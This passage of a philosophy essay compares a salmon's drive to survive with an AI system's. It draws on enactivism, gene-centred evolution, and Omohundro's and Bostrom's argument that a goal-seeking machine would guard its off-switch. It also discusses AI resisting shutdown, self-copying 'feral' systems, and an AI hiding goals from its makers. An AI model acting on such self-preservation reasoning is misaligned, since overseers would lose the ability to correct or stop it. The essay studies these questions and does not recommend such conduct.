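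Asking what reproduction is for gives good reason to doubt that it serves any further purpose. It gives weaker reason to doubt that reproduction is the primary goal, because explanations by purpose have to end somewhere, and Darwinians can end them with reproduction. The spawning salmon also supports their view. Thompson and Foot's approach accounts for the salmon quite well too, since dying after spawning is part of its typical life cycle. But their approach treats survival and reproduction as two activities among many, so it does not make survival the organism's primary goal.

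### Genes need cells, and cells need genes

Calling bodies survival machines suggests that genes could in principle do without them, as the sleeper in Dennett's robot could have used a different robot. Midgley remarks in passing that genes, unlike physical particles, cannot exist without organisms, and enactivists could develop this point. Enzymes copy DNA by separating its two strands and building a new strand along each, and the cell's metabolism supplies the materials and energy. Laboratories copy DNA in test tubes, but they have to add ready-made building blocks and an enzyme that originally came from living cells. So replication is something a working cell does, and it seems strange to call the cell a mere means to it.

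However, self-maintenance also depends on genes. Human red blood cells lose their nucleus, and nearly all their DNA with it, as they mature. They then keep up a simple metabolism for about four months, but they can't make new proteins to replace worn-out ones, and eventually the body breaks them down.

Viruses complicate this further, because a phage has no metabolism of its own, yet its genes replicate effectively inside a bacterium. Genes need some organism that maintains itself, but they need not have helped to build it.

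The origin of life also doesn't settle whether self-maintenance or reproduction is more basic. Some researchers think life began with molecules that could copy themselves, probably RNA or something like it, because RNA can both carry a sequence and speed up reactions. Others think self-sustaining networks of reactions came first and genes arose within them. If Moreno is right that complex self-maintaining systems would have been too fragile without reproduction, the two may have developed together. Definitions of life don't help, since Tooby and Cosmides define it by reproduction and Maturana and Varela by self-production.

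Even a firm answer would settle little about purpose. People had fire long before they had pottery, but a potter's fire is still for firing pots. Genes depend on cells, which is a good objection to the idea that the body serves genes that are independent of it. But this dependence doesn't show that self-maintenance is an organism's real purpose, or cast doubt on the history of selection.

### Constitutive and selected

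Enactivists can accept all of that history. A cell has to mend holes in its membrane to remain a cell, so the mending is constitutive. Selection also favoured it as a means to gene replication, because cells that mended well left more descendants.

These two facts explain different things. Selection works on differences between living things, so it can explain how thoroughly mice repair their tissues, or when a salmon's repairs stop. But there were never any mice without self-repair for selection to eliminate, because an animal that couldn't repair itself at all would have died before it developed into a mouse.

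It therefore doesn't follow from the biology that survival is *merely* instrumental. But this gives enactivists only limited support, because although maintaining itself is part of what an organism is, how long and how well it does so, and what it will give its life for, depend largely on selection.

### The dilemma about origins

The fact that a drive to survive came from somewhere else does not by itself distinguish a salmon from an AI system. If a drive's origin does not determine whose purpose it serves, then survival can be the salmon's own purpose even though selection shaped it, and training does not by itself prevent an AI system's drive to survive from being the system's own. If origin does determine this, then the salmon's drive is derived from whatever selection favoured, just as the AI's is derived from whatever its training rewarded.

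Someone who denies that AIs have purposes of their own might say that a goal is merely instrumental only if it came from somebody's intentions. The people who train an AI want something, and natural selection doesn't. This difference is real, but dogs are a counterexample to the argument. Shepherds produced border collies by breeding from the dogs that herded best. The collie's urge to herd owes a great deal to what the shepherds wanted, but the collie still wants to herd. Some parents have also had a child partly so that her cord blood or bone marrow could save a sick sibling. People don't generally think this gives the child less of a stake in her own life.

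A similar objection applies to Heylighen's argument that AI systems are under pressure to be useful, whereas organisms were under pressure to survive unaided. Farmers bred dairy cows to be useful and protect them from most of what would kill them in the wild, but a cow still maintains itself as actively as its wild ancestors did.

Dennett would object to ignoring an organism's origins when asking what its goals are. In his 1993 reply to critics, he denied that we can work out what an organism has in mind without assuming anything about its evolution. He also saw only a difference of degree between selection and a human designer, since some engineers are "doltish and habit-bound" and adopt whatever solution occurs to them. One of the critics, Jonathan Bennett, thought an animal's behaviour could be enough to identify its goal. If the Situations in which it acts have only one thing in common,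 that each offers a way to get food, we can say it is after food. Dennett and Bennett agreed that evolution or learning can give us confidence that the animal will behave the same way in new situations. But this concerns our evidence for the animal's goal, and the goal itself could still depend on how the animal works now.

Enactivists can escape the dilemma if they base the contrast on present organisation rather than on where goals came from. In a thought experiment that Donald Davidson made famous in 1987, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact copy of him. The copy could equally be of a salmon. This swamp salmon has no ancestors, so selection did not shape it for anything. Yet it gets hungry, its wounds heal, and it dies if it stops producing its own parts. If an ordinary salmon's survival is its own purpose because of how its body works, so is the swamp salmon's.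 Whether the same is true of an AI system would depend on its present organisation, not on how its makers had trained it.

This position is consistent, but enactivists who adopt it can no longer argue, as Jaeger and Bekkers and Ciaunica do, that an AI's goal is not its own because people supplied it. The swamp salmon also has the same glands as any other salmon, so it would eventually stop eating, head for a river, spawn and die. Its present organisation includes whatever ends its self-maintenance, so ignoring its history does not make survival its highest purpose.

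## Whether an AI's survival has the same structure as an organism's

If a drive's origin does not settle whose purpose it serves, the place to look for a difference between a salmon and an AI system is how each works now. Even if both survive "as a means", the salmon's body could be organised very differently from a machine that guards its off-switch.

### When a goal gives a machine a reason to stay on

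Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, described a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Being turned off would stop it from playing, which is a very bad outcome by its own standards, so it will try to prevent anyone from turning it off. He also expected such a robot to copy itself onto other machines. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called tendencies like this drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thought the word misleading because it suggests an urge. We wouldn't say that people have a drive to file their tax returns, even though most people file them to avoid trouble.

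The reasoning compares two probabilities. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the agent's goal is achieved if the agent keeps running, and *q*₀ the chance if it stops. The agent has a reason to stay on when

*q*₁ > *q*₀,

and the reason is stronger the larger the difference. Here are some made-up numbers for Russell's coffee machine:

| Situation | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine is on its way to get the coffee | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
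| The same, but an identical machine is ready to take over | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| There is no coffee left anywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The coffee has arrived | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The machine gains something by guarding its switch only in the first situation. The distinction is less clear in real cases. A machine that is 99% sure it delivered the coffee still has a slight reason to stay on and check. The chess robot can always play another game, so it always has a reason to stay on. Some goals stop depending on the agent before they are achieved, as when a letter has been posted but not yet delivered.

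Bostrom wrote that agents with human-like motives often place some final value on their own survival, meaning that they want it for its own sake, whereas an artificial agent might place none on it. This is close to the enactivists' contrast, although he reaches it without mentioning metabolism. For him, though, the difference depends on how the agent is designed. Someone could presumably build a machine that placed final value on its own survival, and its survival would not then be goal-derived.

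In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Freestone argues that this approach reverses means and end. An AI that failed to keep itself going would disappear before it achieved anything else, so self-perpetuation is its final goal, if anything is, and making paperclips is a means to it. Freestone says the same of organisms, which would give a kind of parity, with survival as the ultimate end in both cases. But the argument confuses a precondition with a purpose. A letter has to stay dry to be legible, but nobody writes letters to keep paper dry. The salmon is also a counterexample unless "self-perpetuation" includes copying genes, and the essay tends to switch between the two meanings.

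### After the coffee and after spawning

An animal's maintenance of its own body follows a similar rule. A parent's survival matters to selection only through the offspring it can still expect to have, so selection favours repairs only while they add more to future reproduction than they take from present reproduction. A salmon growing at sea still has all its offspring ahead of it, and repairs take little from its reproduction because it is not yet breeding. Suppose that at spawning time, thorough repairs would give it a 2% chance of breeding again, with as many young the second time as the first. In a population of steady size, selection would favour those repairs only if they reduced the number of its present young by less than 2%.

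Under both rules, survival counts only for its effect on something else, and that effect can disappear. So far the comparison favours the parity argument, but the machine and the fish stop protecting themselves for different reasons.

The coffee machine applies the rule itself. If it learns that there is no coffee left anywhere, it no longer has a reason to guard its switch. The salmon does no such reasoning, because selection in effect applied the rule to its ancestors, and it inherited a body that breaks down when certain hormones rise. The castrated kokanee could no longer reproduce, yet their bodies kept repairing themselves because the hormones never surged.

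The machine can also lose its reason to stay on without deteriorating. After it delivers the coffee, all its parts can still work, and it can fetch another cup the next day. The salmon's organs begin to fail before it has finished spawning, partly because of the same hormones that let it spawn. The machine would be more like the salmon if it had to use up its own parts to provide the coffee.

### Training in the place of selection

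A defender of parity who wants to extend the comparison beyond one imaginary machine needs to match the parts of evolution to the parts of AI development. Training can correspond to natural selection, and the running system to the body. It is harder to say what corresponds to genes. One candidate is the system's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the system responds. The other is the training objective, the measure of success that training uses.

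Weights resemble genes because engineers copy them from machine to machine and every running copy depends on them. But a running system that resists shutdown usually doesn't help preserve its weights, which remain in storage whatever happens to it. By contrast, a salmon's genes reach its offspring only if the salmon lives long enough to spawn. The AI system's objective has more to do with why it behaves as it does, but the system doesn't copy its objective. The objective is more like fitness, the standard by which some variants do better than others, than like a gene. The parity argument gives genes two roles, since bodies copy them and supposedly exist for their sake, but no single part of an AI system seems to have both roles.

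The two cases also differ in how self-preservation arises. Selection directly favoured salmon that escaped from seals, because they left more young. Training gives Russell's machine a goal, and the machine then infers that it must survive to achieve it. A closer match for the salmon would be a system that could earn no more reward in training once someone switched it off, so training would strengthen whatever behaviour kept it on. The system might then keep resisting shutdown even when this served no goal, much as hatchling turtles crawl towards hotel lights even when this leads them away from the sea.

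The parity argument is strongest for a system like this. The system's tendency to survive would have the same kind of explanation as the salmon's, since in each case an earlier process strengthened the tendency because of its effects.

Whether AI development produces such tendencies depends on what it favours. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition will subject AI systems to natural selection, which tends to produce selfish creatures. He relied on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet these conditions too, yet breeders made many of them meek and obedient by killing the aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction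 and what they want. People still decide which AI systems to develop and release, so Boudry and Friederich call these systems domesticated. They don't mean that the systems are safe, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs.

They point to other differences from typical natural selection. Engineers make large, deliberate changes, sometimes starting from scratch, and companies borrow from one another, so lines of descent mix. Talk of selfish replicators is also less useful when people choose what gets copied. It is simpler to say that people like floppy ears than to say that cocker spaniel genes manipulate people by producing them. The same seems true of the weights of a popular AI model, which is another reason to doubt that weights can take the place of genes.

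Boudry and Friederich nevertheless give the parity argument some support. They explain animal selfishness as a product of selection, and expect the same explanation to hold for machines. They would expect AI systems that "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision for many generations, to develop animal-like drives, including resistance to being switched off. On their view, the current difference between wild animals and AI systems depends on how people manage AI development and could disappear.

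The domestication argument does not answer Omohundro's, which they deliberately leave aside. Even a perfectly docile machine that wants only to bring its owner coffee has a reason to stay on, because it can't bring coffee when it is off. This also weakens one of their replies. They reject the suggestion that a selfish AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it, because it assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. But an AI with no selfishness could have a similar reason to hide any goal its makers would want to remove.

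### Making the parts

Four questions bring out how a salmon differs from an AI system running on ordinary computers:

| Question | Salmon | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| What produces its parts? | Its own metabolism, using food | Factories and technicians |
| What happens to them when activity stops? | They soon begin to decay | They stay much as they were |
| Does it represent survival as a means? | Presumably not | It may, if it reasons about its goals |
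| Can anyone copy or restore it? | No | Yes |

The parity argument is weakest on the first question. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) argue that an AI could not generate its own hardware the way an organism generates its tissues, and that any agency it seems to have belongs to the people who created it. Their claim about agency faces the dilemma about origins, because it concerns who made the machine. Their claim about hardware avoids that dilemma and is true of the AI systems people use today.

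Engineers might be able to change that. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, a response to Seth's argument about life and consciousness, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a solar-powered robot that moves towards the light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart without power. When it detects a fault in its leg, it orders a new part, checks that the part is compatible and installs it. It has three processors, so it can eject a faulty one and run on the other two until a replacement arrives. Sensors inside its plastic shell detect light coming through cracks.

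The obvious objection is that the robot only installs its parts, while factories make them. Schwitzgebel answers that people can't make certain vitamins and amino acids either, and sometimes order them online. The robot could also do a little manufacturing, such as joining three pieces into a leg. To answer the objection that cells renew themselves constantly, he suggests putting the robot in an acidic environment where it has to keep coating its shell with fresh lacquer.

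Maturana and Varela's definition seems stricter, since an autopoietic system's components must regenerate the processes that produced them. The robot's processors came from a chip factory, which the robot does nothing to regenerate. Vitamins are different because the body uses them to run enzymes and other parts that it builds itself, whereas a processor arrives finished.

Still, this is a difference of degree. Hermit crabs live in shells that snails made, and a person with a donated kidney is as alive as anyone else. A robot that could make all its own parts, including its chips, from raw materials would come much closer to meeting the definition. Schwitzgebel points out that Maturana and Varela defined a machine's organisation by the relations between its components, without specifying what the components are made of.

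*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues instead that no purely computational process can reproduce the organisation of a living thing, because a physical process counts as computation only when an observer interprets it that way. Even if this is right, it does not exclude the robot, which is not purely computational because it also replaces its own legs. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* notes that Seth could restrict autopoiesis to its biological form, but would then have to explain why consciousness requires that form. An enactivist who restricted autopoiesis in the same way in an account of purpose would have to explain why purpose requires the biological form.

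The robot supports levelling up, but only by meeting the enactivists' own criterion. If it has a stake in its survival, that is because it maintains itself. Russell's coffee machine doesn't maintain itself, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to it.

### When the activity stops

Schwitzgebel's electromagnets are meant to give a robot the weakness that Bekkers and Ciaunica emphasise in organisms, whose bodies decay when metabolism stops. But a power cut would separate the robot's modules without damaging them, and anyone could put them back together. The method also seems too easy, since fitting electromagnets to the coffee machine would make it collapse in a power cut without obviously giving it more of a stake in anything.

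*The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) offers a more useful test. It distinguishes stipulated conditions for continued functioning from constitutive ones, which a system must itself be able to maintain in order to operate. It argues that something is really at stake only when the conditions are constitutive. Nobody can remove a salmon's need for oxygen, but a programmer could delete the rule that a computer game character "dies" when its energy score reaches zero, and the character would carry on.

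By this test, a robot that has to find light to keep its processors running has something at stake, with or without electromagnets. An AI system in a data centre usually doesn't, because the centre's staff and equipment keep the power on. Engineers can also pause such a system mid-task and resume it a week later from a saved record.

### Survival as a means

Russell's machine represents its survival as a means, which the salmon presumably doesn't. People sometimes represent their survival that way. A father may give up smoking to see his children grow up, but he doesn't think about them when he jumps out of the way of a bus.

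It is not obvious where current AI systems belong. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds consistent but weak evidence that some models act to stay in operation. According to the paper, this evidence cannot yet show whether the models pursue survival as a means to a goal or whether the test scenarios prompted the behaviour.

Heylighen denies that Omohundro and Bostrom's reasoning applies to any realistic intelligence, because a system that judged every step by its effect on a single goal would have too many possible plans to compare. Chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, has 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. The problem is worse outside chess, where a machine trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips might replace wood with metal because of termites, then have to deal with rust, and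 so on without end. Animals avoid this problem by having many separate preferences, such as tastes and fears, that each respond to part of the situation, and language models avoid it by choosing steps that are plausible given the human writing they learned from.

This is a good argument against a machine that plans for everything, but a machine can notice someone reaching for its switch without listing every possible obstacle. Human writing is full of people and fictional robots who want to stay alive, so resisting may be a plausible next step for a model trained on it. The model could then protect itself by imitation, without having a metabolism or reasoning that it must survive to achieve a goal.

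Heylighen intends to separate AI systems from organisms, but his account makes language models more like animals in one respect. He says that these models absorb many, sometimes inconsistent values, with no single measure of success, which makes them less single-minded than Russell's machine. On his view, they still differ from animals because an animal's preferences regulate a body it has to keep alive, while a model's preferences came from people and regulate no such body. This supports parity about how a system can make choices, but not about whether it has a stake in them.

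### Copies and backups

Software agents may be able to make exact copies of themselves, and Bostrom noted that such an agent need not have much reason to preserve any particular copy. It has more reason to preserve its goal. If someone reprograms a coffee machine to make tea, it keeps running but makes no coffee, which by its original standard is as bad as being switched off. An animal, by contrast, can survive a change of goals, as a salmon does when it stops feeding and heads upriver to spawn.

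Copying also makes it harder to say what would count as an AI's survival. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes work that lists several things a model could consider itself to be, including one running instance, the weights, a persona or a whole lineage of models. According to that work, which of these a model identifies with can affect its behaviour as much as changing its goals. A model that identified with its weights might not object to a single conversation ending.

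When an AI system's reason to survive comes from its goal, that reason does not depend on replication, even if the system has copies. Such a system can still resemble a worker bee. Suppose that a thousand copies share a goal, and one shuts down to free computing power for the others. This may serve the goal better, just as a bee's sting can save a nest full of relatives. But selection favours the sting only if those the bee saves are likely to carry the same genes, whereas the coffee machine loses its reason to survive if anyone else will bring the coffee, including a person or an unrelated robot.

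Kiefer links the ease of copying digital systems to their lack of real motivation. On this view, real motivation requires what the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation, in which the software is lost when its hardware fails. Random physical fluctuations in a living brain help make up what the animal believes and wants, while a digital computer has to suppress such fluctuations to keep its code exact. Kiefer compares the computer to a sign made of flaming letters, where the message depends on the shape of the letters and anything else that glowed would work as well as fire.

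This counts against parity, because an ordinary AI system would lack something that every salmon has. But Kiefer also gives up Jaeger's claim that an organism's primary goal is to continue existing. Kiefer traces motivation to a general tendency towards higher entropy, which is roughly a wider spread of possible states, and treats an organism's particular drives as the form this tendency takes in a particular body. Kiefer describes preserving one local structure no matter what as characteristic of cancer. This view is consistent with the death of a salmon or a stinging bee, but it doesn't make survival a means to gene replication either.

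Entropy probably can't explain so much. A data centre produces entropy too, and Kiefer concedes that the basic account of agency seems at first to rule nothing out. The hardware condition is mainly what excludes systems, and it doesn't require a system to produce its own parts. Researchers are already trying to build analogue hardware that uses its own physical noise to compute. If they succeed, a machine could meet Kiefer's condition while still depending on a factory for every component, and enactivists would have to decide whether that was enough.
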